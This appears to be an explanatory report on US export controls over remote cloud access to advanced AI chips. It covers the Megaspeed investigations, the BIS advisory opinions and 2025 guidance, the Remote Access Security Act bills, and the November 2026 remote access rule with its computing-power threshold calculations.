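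Malaysia opened a third inquiry, which Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* says is about whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left the country. This inquiry comes closest to the central issue because it concerns where the machines are now.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law. On 12 November 2026 it announced it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It has not published a result.

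### Megaspeed in November 2026

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company spun off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, bought about $2 billion of NVIDIA chips. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese customers get around American export controls. NVIDIA said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

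It matters for export controls whether NVIDIA's contacts influenced its sales to Megaspeed or the government's investigation. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its inquiry in 2025 and passed it to the Justice Department after NVIDIA's top lawyer, citing a senior Commerce official's consent, contacted investigators. According to 黃's summary, Commerce officials replied that the senior official had neither told investigators to share information with NVIDIA nor interfered in their work. According to the joint statement, the handover followed the June visit.

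On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four Megaspeed subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed the Commerce Department for not acting sooner. The seven companies now need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse one. Shipments already on their way had until 23 December to arrive.

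BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. It made no finding that they had done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. Alibaba called Apex's inclusion "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to use all legal avenues.

The listing caused a second dispute because BIS left out a footnote that it often attaches to such entries to cover goods made abroad with American technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing could block sales of NVIDIA's chips, which are made in Asia, without that footnote. BIS answered that other regulations already gave it authority over all such chips and that exporting them to Megaspeed was now illegal, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central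 to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

The listing mainly restricts what Megaspeed and Apex can receive. It does not generally forbid remote rental, and Megaspeed can keep running the chips it already owns as long as it can maintain them without American parts and software. Alibaba's access to those chips now depends more on the separate licence rule for data centres.

### Rental and diversion

When a Chinese company rents chips in a Southeast Asian data centre, the chips stay where the exporter said they would go, and only data and results travel. Diversion means moving the chips themselves to a place or user that the law does not allow. An owner who leases 1,000 chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company may have the same customer and earn a similar sum as one who ships them on to China. Shipping them would have broken the older American rules, but leasing them would have done so only if the owner knew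 of a prohibited use.

Members of Congress who wanted to stop rentals accepted the distinction between exporting chips and providing remote access to them. Representative Mike Lawler told the House that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for his bill to extend the controls to it, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026).

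News reports have not always distinguished diverting chips to China from renting Chinese companies remote access to them. The Associated Press article on ABC News says Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips to China in violation of export controls. A photo caption in McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) says it is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies. The evidence that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba is strong, but it cannot prove that Megaspeed diverted chips. If anything, the rental would be an innocent reason for Megaspeed's large purchases.

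Outsiders have little evidence of where the servers are. Trade records show servers entering Malaysia but may miss those that later leave illegally. Company accounts give the value of equipment but not its location. A visitor to a data centre sees only the racks in one building on one day, and a company with sites in several countries may have servers in transit or in storage. An owner can also have good commercial reasons to keep its customers and sites secret.

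The power supply at an owner's data centres gives a rough check on how many chips can be running there. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s at full load need about 125 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the owner's sites could supply only 50 megawatts, about 60,000 of those chips could not be running there. They might have been diverted, but they might also be in a warehouse until a new building is ready, and the calculation cannot show which.

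A count by serial number is much better because investigators can compare NVIDIA's sales records with the chips in the racks and in storage, then ask for proof of what happened to any that are missing. Megaspeed's promised census could settle the matter if it covers every site and someone independent of the company can repeat it. Journalists cannot make that comparison without access to the buildings, and the authorities that had access have not published one.

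By November 2026 the Justice Department had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips under the Trump administration. These cases make it reasonable to suspect a large, secretive buyer, but they are not evidence about Megaspeed.

### Ties to drones, driving software and defence

None of the published accounts of these leases mentions drones. The leases also cover far more chips than a small drone detector needs, which suggests the chips are for other work, mostly large language models and services for millions of users.

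Large clusters matter more for general robot models. INF Tech's 2,304 chips could supply the 50,000 H100-hours used for GR00T N1 in less than a day, even if they were no faster than H100s. ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips could supply the 22 million chip-hours used for NVIDIA's Cosmos models in under a month. A customer could run such a project as part of its ordinary use of the cluster, and no one could tell from the lease.

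The documented ties concern the companies as a whole:

| Customer | Documented tie | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since June 2026, and the PLA has asked for its Qwen models | That chips rented from Megaspeed helped to train a model for military drones |
| Tencent | On the same list since January 2025, which it disputes | That its capacity in Japan serves any defence project |
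| ByteDance | Published a model for a two-armed robot in 2025, before the reported Malaysian plan | That its overseas chips train robots or drones |
| INF Tech | None known, and the company denies doing military research | Any military use at all |

The Pentagon's list is weak evidence about any particular data centre because it reflects the American government's judgement of a company, and Alibaba is fighting its inclusion in court. 观察者网's *阿里巴巴回应子公司被列入美实体清单* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California sided with Alibaba in October, but the ruling concerned restrictions on lobbying and did not settle whether Alibaba belongs on the list.

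Alibaba has a clearer connection to driving software. In 2022 the carmaker XPeng opened a computing centre with Alibaba's cloud division to train its driver-assistance models, but that centre is in Inner Mongolia. Chinese rules require a security review before companies send important vehicle data abroad, and they treat detailed road recordings as sensitive mapping data. Training on recordings of Chinese streets is therefore easier in China. An overseas cluster is better suited to training models for cars sold in other countries, or to training on simulated driving and public data. A lease for general computing power would not have to mention any of these uses.

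## The American position that renting computing power is not an export

The view that a cloud provider exports nothing when it rents out a computer goes back to a four-page advisory opinion that BIS issued on 13 January 2009 (BIS 2009). An advisory opinion is a written reply to one company about one set of facts. In this case, an unnamed provider had asked in October 2008 how the EAR applied to cloud computing and to grid computing, an older way of sharing many scattered machines.

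### The five questions of 2009

The provider explained that customers stored data or ran programs on its machines over the internet, and that it could not see what those programs were. It mainly asked whether this service was subject to the EAR. BIS said the service was not, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. BIS did not count the use of a computer as an item.

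This reasoning covers only computing capacity. A provider that also sends the customer software subject to the EAR is exporting that software. BIS treats unpublished manuals, instructions and consulting as technology, so those can need a licence too. A provider has to check the rules before it sends a foreign customer an unpublished guide to training on its cluster. The power-line company from the earlier example installs its own training program and receives no such software or technology from the provider.

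The provider also asked who exports the results. The regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States with the authority to send an item abroad. When a customer in Brazil downloads trained weights from a server in California, the customer gets the main benefit, so BIS concluded that the provider was not the exporter. But the customer could not be the exporter either, because it was not in the United States. An ordinary use of cloud computing could therefore involve an export without anyone who fit the definition of an exporter.

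Another question concerned License Exception APP, which let companies ship certain computers abroad without an individual licence if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS therefore already restricted remote access to some machines as a condition of shipping them. It decided that the condition did not apply to a cloud where a job might run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which. That reason is weaker for AI training, since a customer may keep the same eight chips for weeks and the provider knows which ones they are.

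BIS said that a provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. It warned that Treasury Department sanctions might still require a licence for some customers, and that a provider's obligations could vary with the facts.

### Foreign staff, online software and encrypted data

A second opinion, in 2011, dealt with foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS decided that the provider needed no deemed-export licence for them, because it was not the exporter of that data. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that the opinions made the cloud's users responsible for compliance.

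BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) responds to a company that asked about programs customers use in the cloud without downloading them. It applies the 2009 reasoning. The foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country, although technology might. The opinion reaches the same conclusion for foreign government users of certain controlled encryption software.

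Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* calls this a "literalist view of software exports". A foreigner who runs Photoshop on a remote server can do everything a local copy would allow, with perhaps a slight lag. The objection applies equally to chips, since a rented H100 trains a detector as well as an owned one. BIS was following the wording of its regulations, which apply to what someone sends rather than what the recipient becomes able to do.

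Under a 2016 amendment that helped cloud users, sending or storing unclassified technology or source code no longer counts as an export if it stays encrypted from end to end and the user does not intentionally store it in a Country Group D:5 country. The export happens only when someone abroad, or a foreigner in the United States, receives the means to read it. The rule suits backups better than training, because a training program has to read its data unencrypted on the rented machine.

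### Weapons and military users

Under the 2009 opinion, providers were still subject to section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts what "US persons" may do even when no item subject to the regulations is involved. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. In 2009 the section barred them from performing a service without a licence if they knew it would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS told the provider that renting out computing capacity counted as a service under this section.

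The regulations define some unmanned aircraft with a range of at least 300 kilometres as missiles, so the restriction can apply to large drones. In 2021 BIS extended the US-person rule to cover support for military-intelligence users (the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of armed forces) in China, Russia and several other countries.

A separate military end-use rule requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer certain items when the sender knows they are for a military use or user. For Russia, the rule covers all items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and for China it covers those on a specified list. Renting out computing power does not normally trigger the rule if no item is moved.

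| Rule | When it applies | Effect on a rental of computing capacity alone |
|---|---|---|
| US-person rule, weapons of mass destruction and missiles | An American knowingly supports the work | Can require a licence |
| US-person rule, military intelligence | An American knowingly supports a covered user or use | Can require a licence |
| Military end-use rule | Someone exports or transfers a covered item for military use | Normally none |
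| Entity List | Someone exports or transfers an item to a listed organisation | Normally none |
| Treasury sanctions | An American deals with a sanctioned person or country | Can forbid the service |

Suppose an American provider rents eight chips to a foreign army unit that wants to train a detector for small quadcopters with a range of 10 kilometres. Because the unit does not work on missiles or weapons of mass destruction and is not an intelligence organisation, the US-person rule might not apply, even if the provider knew everything about the job. The State Department's arms-export rules restrict technical help with military equipment, but it is less clear how they apply to a provider that supplies only computing time. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that BIS was the only main export agency to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing.

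### What a provider knows

The US-person rule depends on knowledge, which the EAR define as being certain or nearly certain that something exists or will happen, or being aware of "a high probability" that it does or will. BIS can infer such awareness if someone deliberately avoids finding out.

The provider's limited view of its customers therefore matters. A detector for cracked insulators and one for armoured vehicles use the chips in nearly the same way. If nothing about the customer suggests a weapons project, the provider probably lacks knowledge and needs no licence, even if the customer is running one.

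A provider can no longer rely on the general privacy of its service if a support engineer helping a customer fix its training program finds folders of labelled images of missile launchers, or if the invoices go to a military intelligence institute. It must then find out more or stop providing the service. A provider that looks closely at its customers is therefore more likely to learn something that creates a legal duty than one that checks only billing details. The rule against deliberate ignorance limits the advantage of not looking, but it does not require providers to inspect customers' work routinely.

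The rule also depends on whether the provider is a US person. A Malaysian company that rents out chips in its own data centre is not one, although an American engineer on its staff is.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with rules that varied by group of countries. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, worked mainly by controlling which data centres could receive chips and on what terms. It did not declare renting computing power to be an export.

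The AI Diffusion Rule split an existing authorisation for trusted data centres into a universal and a national version, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The rule also added warning signs involving model weights for exporters to look for.

The control on weights, list entry 4E091, applied only to unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training YOLO26s from scratch takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁸, so the threshold was some 27 million times higher. NVIDIA's whole family of Cosmos models would have fallen short of it too, even if every chip had run at its full 16-bit speed for the whole project:

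22 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989.5 × 10¹² ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and American allies. The administration did not issue the promised replacement at the time, so companies could not tell which parts of BIS's earlier thinking still applied.

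### The guidance of May 2025

On the same day BIS (2025) published a two-page policy statement on chips used to train AI models, describing it as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It set out three activities that may need a licence:

- Someone exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China.
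- A cloud provider that already has the chips transfers them, in the legal sense of a change of end use or end user, for such training.
- A US person provides support or a service, knowing that it may assist such training.

All three cases also require knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so a Chinese customer alone is not enough. The wording is easy to misread because BIS states this condition once, above the list, while the list itself mentions only where the customer is headquartered.

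The second activity departs furthest from the 2009 position. If a change of end use counts as a transfer, an operator can make a transfer by giving a chip a different job, even if the chip never leaves its rack in Malaysia. BIS did not explain when a new tenant counts as a change of end use. If every new job counted, a busy data centre would make thousands of transfers a day.

BIS also warned companies against deliberately ignoring the facts, and said it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for harmful AI training even if the company had broken no rule. A Malaysian operator not covered by the US-person rule could still lose its supply of chips if it were listed. The law firm Hughes Hubbard considered BIS's statement especially relevant to foreign data centres with Chinese clients.

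Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* stresses that such guidance is not regulation, although it means BIS expects companies to find out more. The BIS statement also does not change the conclusion about the quadcopter example, because training an ordinary short-range military drone is not one of the two uses BIS named.

### H200 exports and their remote users

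BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, relaxed US policy on selling NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. BIS had normally refused licences for these sales. Under the new policy, it considers each application on its merits if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and the exporter meets a list of conditions. One condition caps sales to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

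Several other requirements concern people who will use the chips over a network. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is there. It must describe how the data centre will check its customers. It must also confirm that no military user, military-intelligence user or organisation on the Entity List will have remote access.

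Northwestern Polytechnical University, which sought to rent H200s in June 2026, is on the Entity List. A Chinese data centre that had received H200s under such a licence would have broken its conditions by taking the university as a customer.

Another condition applies if the data centre rents out infrastructure. The exporter must verify that the data centre will not pass on weights trained on the chips to any user not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. The condition sets no minimum model size, so as worded it covers a 40-megabyte detector as well as a large language model. Checking this would be difficult, because a customer who has downloaded a small file can copy it without the data centre's help.

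Under the rule, BIS kept its policy of normally refusing chips for Chinese companies' sites outside China. Oddly, this meant a Shanghai company might get a licence to install H200s in Shanghai but would normally be refused one for Malaysia, where it could still rent the same chips.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to control exports, reexports, in-country transfers and some activities of US persons, but does not list remote access. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the office of Senator Dave McCormick, describes the 2018 act as not explicitly addressing such access. McCormick went further in a statement that Latham & Watkins quote, saying that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models on advanced chips remotely.

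McCormick's statement is too broad to describe all rentals, given the US-person rule, but it fairly describes a Chinese company renting chips for ordinary commercial training.

The House of Representatives passed a first version of the bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced a new version, H.R. 2683, in April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 51 votes to none. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Another 39 members did not vote, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*.

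Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reproduces the short debate, in which nobody spoke against the bill. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, argued for it by saying, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Gabe Amo, a Democrat, blamed President Trump for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it, and said that no clear or consistent safeguards against remote access remained.

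The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 act allows the government to control. The bill would not itself forbid any rental, and BIS would have to write regulations stating which items, customers and uses need a licence. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act*, S. 3519, which McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden introduced in December 2025, would do the same within narrower limits.

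| | H.R. 2683 | S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under American export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Service | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service only |
| User's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and away from the item |
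| Finding by the Commerce Secretary | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| End date | None | Ten years after enactment |

Even a House cosponsor, Republican Michael Baumgartner, confused the two texts. He told members that the bill defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from a few countries, and gave three examples of dangerous use. The definition and the examples are in the Senate bill, not in the text the House was about to pass.

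The Senate's examples are training models that help to make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyber attacks or evade human control; using tools for offensive cyber operations; and surveillance that undermines human rights. The list does not include drones or conventional weapons. Because it is introduced by "such as", the Secretary could act on other risks, but only after finding that the use had already demonstrated such a risk.

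### Infrastructure, platforms and finished software

The main drafting dispute is over which cloud services to include. Platform as a service falls between infrastructure as a service and finished software, and the provider runs more of the software than it does when renting out bare machines. For example, the power-line company could upload its labelled images to a managed training service, choose a few settings and download a finished detector without logging in to a server.

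S. 3519 would not cover the managed service, even though it could use the same chips and produce the same weights. The brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore recommends extending the bill to platforms, including any managed service on which a customer can train, fine-tune or run a model. Otherwise, a customer who needed a licence could avoid the requirement by choosing another product from the same provider.

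Adding finished software is harder to justify, because it could bring a vast number of low-risk programs under export control. It would also cover hosted AI models, which the House text already appears to cover. IAPS does not reject this outright, but argues that Congress should set careful limits if it wants BIS to control access to models.

IAPS cites a 2026 letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals worldwide. The letter relied on the military-intelligence rules and referred to sending or taking a model out of the United States. Anthropic shut off access to the models, which suggests it thought the licence requirement covered remote use. Under the reasoning of the 2014 opinion, however, a foreigner who uses software on an American server does not export it. An explicit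 statute would settle the question.

### Objections and replies

Law firms that advise the industry have focused on the bill's breadth. Latham & Watkins notes that the House text could apply to many technologies besides AI chips, and advises companies to plan for losing cloud access while a licence application is pending. The sponsors reply that their target is AI computing for China, and BIS could limit its regulations to that. But a later administration could widen those regulations again under the House text, whereas the Senate version would write its limits into the law.

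Cost is another concern. Latham & Watkins suggests measures such as screening customers by location and internet address, checking identities more strictly and logging who uses which machine. Large providers already do much of this, but a small one might have to build the systems. The Senate bill addresses this concern by requiring the Commerce Department to tell Congress how any planned rule would affect American cloud companies' competitiveness. Within a year of enactment, the department would also have to report on how to protect applicants' privacy and keep their costs down.

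The benefit of a licence requirement depends on how much computing Chinese customers would lose. IAPS cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips, which would raise its total supply of advanced AI computing by about 60 per cent. If it is renting that much, a licence requirement could considerably slow the training of large models, unless the customers found other suppliers or more Chinese chips.

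The case is much weaker for small drone software. Neither bill sets a minimum amount of computing, so BIS could in principle require a licence for a single chip. Providers would then have to examine customers who spend only a few dollars to fine-tune a detector.

In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced a lighter measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would help providers that already suspect misuse, but it does nothing about those that never check for it, a problem that BIS's proposed customer-identification rule of 2024 was meant to address.

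### The bill's progress in the Senate

After the House vote, H.R. 2683 went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had S. 3519. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reported that the legislation was still pending on 30 July. It gave the legislation a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

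In September 2025, Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* proposed adding a remote-access provision to that year's defence bill. In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Lawler, 2026) proposed adding the House-passed text to the new bill. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the defence bill. These were apparently the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, not Lawler's measure.

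Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. By early December there was no public sign that the Senate had passed the Remote Access Security Act, alone or as part of another bill. BIS had issued its own rule in November, using its existing power over the chips that data centres receive. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

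## The American remote access rule of November 2026

BIS's remote access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Renting out the computing power still needs no licence. BIS controls it indirectly, through the chips that data centres need to provide it.

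*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a 132-page interim final rule that the Commerce Department issued without prior notice or comment, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Such a rule binds companies at once, but the agency can revise it after reading their comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

Unusually, BIS credited the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. ABC News reported that the rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive, following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

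The rule uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call artificial intelligence. BIS explains in a footnote that it is following an executive order on terminology. The new name doesn't change which chips the rule covers. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is a chip such as the H100.

### A licence that depends on the tenants

The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, is an end-use control. Suppose an American supplier sells 1,000 H100s to a data-centre operator in Poland, a destination that would not normally require a licence. The supplier now needs one if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will give a company from Macau or a D:5 country access to a significant volume of computing power. A later owner with the same knowledge also needs a licence to send the chips on to Spain or sell them to another operator in Poland.

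The control covers chips under entry 3A090, except separately listed memory, and computers that contain them. It also covers equipment that reaches the same performance but is listed elsewhere for another reason, such as encryption, as well as the related software and technology. The main part of 3A090 starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 for a single chip, so an A100, at about 5,000, is just above the threshold. Morrison Foerster adds that companies cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American content, so a server built in Taiwan around NVIDIA's chips is covered no matter how small that share is.

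"Knowledge" has its usual meaning in the regulations, which includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS also expects exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. A supplier in the big Southeast Asian leases could hardly have claimed ignorance if it knew the buyer was ordering the chips for one Chinese tenant.

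The customer's nationality depends on where the company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company counts as Chinese, while a German company with Chinese engineers does not. The rule also covers indirect access, such as when the Shanghai company uses a data centre through a reseller. The restricted data centres can be in any foreign country, although Johnson's article places them in the embargoed countries themselves.

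The section has no test of military purpose. A Shanghai bank and a Shanghai weapons laboratory need the same licence for the same amount of computing power, although BIS may treat their applications differently. A supplier therefore does not have to guess what a tenant will train, which was the main difficulty with the 2025 guidance.

BIS calls the control a logical extension of its existing limits on Chinese companies' own chips. But it will consider applications under section 744.24 case by case, while it normally refuses chips for a Chinese company's own data centre abroad. So a Chinese company may still find it easier to rent a large cluster in Malaysia than to own one there.

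The rule probably does not cover data centres in the United States. BIS built it around movements and transfers of hardware, and a supplier that trucks chips from California to Virginia does not export, reexport or transfer them as the regulations define those terms. If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, that law would cover a Chinese company that rents those chips from abroad.

BIS's 2009 opinion that renting out computing capacity was not an export also still applies in part. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, concludes that the rule narrows that position considerably but does not, on its face, overturn it. A provider that rents eight chips to a Chinese university is in much the same legal position as before.

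### The threshold in chips

A volume of computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12 million in aggregate TPP. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

So 757 H100s stay just below the threshold and 758 exceed it. The same limit applies to the newer H200, which has more memory but the same TPP.

NVIDIA rates the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell processors, at 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 10,000 trillion per processor. TPP excludes the speedup from sparsity, which lowers the figure to 5,000 trillion per processor.

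5,000 × 8 = 40,000

12,000,000 / 40,000 = 300

NVIDIA uses the name GB200 for a module that combines two Blackwell processors with one conventional processor, so 300 Blackwell processors make up only 150 modules. Four full racks have a TPP of 11.5 million, and a fifth takes the total over the threshold.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
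| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Blackwell processor in a GB200 | About 40,000 | About 300 |

758 H100s fill 95 servers and draw up to about 950 kilowatts before cooling. At the price Indosat paid for its Jakarta racks, 300 Blackwell processors would cost about $13 million. An installation of this size is small by the standards of the companies that rent in Southeast Asia. ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips in Malaysia would have a total processing performance of about 1.4 billion, or 120 times the threshold. The whole 15,000-chip cluster near Osaka that Tencent reportedly uses is at 50 times the threshold.

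### Whose computing power counts

Suppose two unrelated Shanghai companies each rent 500 H100s in the same building. Each company's chips have a total processing performance of 7.9 million, which is below the threshold, but the combined figure is 15.8 million. It is unclear whether the operator has to add the two totals together.

BIS's explanation of the rule supports both readings. One passage describes access for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, while others describe volumes supplied to "companies". The law firms' summaries differ in the same way. Wiley Rein writes "an entity", and Morrison Foerster writes "companies". Morrison Foerster lists the method of aggregation among the key issues that the industry should raise in its comments.

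The rule's purpose supports counting all customers' computing power together. Otherwise a data centre could give ten Chinese companies access to 700 H100s each, with a combined total processing performance of 111 million, without a licence. However, the rule's stated concern is the training of advanced models, and a company with 700 chips cannot train a model that needs 7,000. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator will use the combined total.

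TPP measures speed, so it is also unclear how to count use that varies over time. Two customers might use the same 500 chips on alternate days, or one customer might reserve 1,000 chips and use half of them. An operator needs to know whether to count reserved capacity, peak use or something else, because the choice could decide whether it needs a licence.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole, including over digital connections. For example, an operator with three sites might rent 300 H100s at each to the same Chinese customer. Each site alone supplies 4.7 million, but if the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million, which is over the threshold.

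Many cloud providers work this way, moving jobs and copying data between buildings so that a power failure at one does not stop the service. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing they provide to customers from the listed countries separate. The definition depends on how the machines work together, so a shared building or a common owner would not by itself decide the matter.

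### New tenants and existing ones

Section 744.24 also applies after the chips have arrived. If the Polish operator buys 1,000 H100s for European customers, loses those customers two years later and then leases all the chips to a Shanghai company, the operator itself needs a licence, even though the chips never move. The rule makes clear that this change of end use counts as a transfer, whether or not the current owner took part in the original sale.

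The 2025 guidance left unclear when a new tenant's arrival would count as a transfer, but the new rule sets a numerical threshold. If the Polish company leases only 700 chips to the Shanghai customer, section 744.24 does not require a licence. If it later leases the customer another 100, the total rises to 12.7 million and the section requires one.

Data centres that already served such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Qualifying shipments that were already on their way have a separate grace period of 30 days.

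The threat of future restrictions is an odd sanction for missing a licence deadline. BIS may have chosen it because an operator who keeps the same customer on the same chips has not exported or transferred anything since the rule began, so an unlicensed transaction may be hard to identify. Cutting off future supplies avoids that problem, and it could be effective because a data centre that cannot buy new chips will soon have little to offer customers who want the latest ones.

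BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave these companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls the claims "significant but contestable". BIS's own record offers a good deal of support for contesting them, since its 2009 and 2014 opinions treated remote computing as outside the regulations and it calls section 744.24 a new control.

The 2025 guidance gives BIS some basis for claims about earlier transfers, but it concerned training AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It gave an operator that leased chips to a Chinese company for an ordinary commercial model little reason to think it needed a licence. BIS could still use its view of earlier transfers in an enforcement case, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to assess that risk promptly.

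### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products, videos or posts a user sees next. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could benefit companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on such software and need many chips to run it.

An H100 can run a recommender system in the evening and train an object detector overnight. The provider would see two periods of heavy use and might not be able to tell what had changed. An exemption based on what the software does therefore depends on the customer's honesty or on some way to check what the customer is running. The rest of section 744.24 largely avoids this problem because its rules depend on where the customer is headquartered and the number of chips.

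### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. This requirement applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

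Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country requirement if the reports BIS requires, which Stan describes as monthly, are filed. The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia could receive chips without a country licence but would still need an end-use licence to supply 1,000 H100s to a Chinese tenant.

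BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export-control system. Other parts of the rule tighten the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make on designers, and formally withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Reactions from China, Malaysia and Singapore

China objected at once. At a press briefing on 17 November, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's law to conduct in another. The rule does work this way, since a Malaysian company may need American permission to lease a machine in Malaysia to a customer from China. The United States claims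 jurisdiction because the chip, or the technology used to make it, is of American origin.

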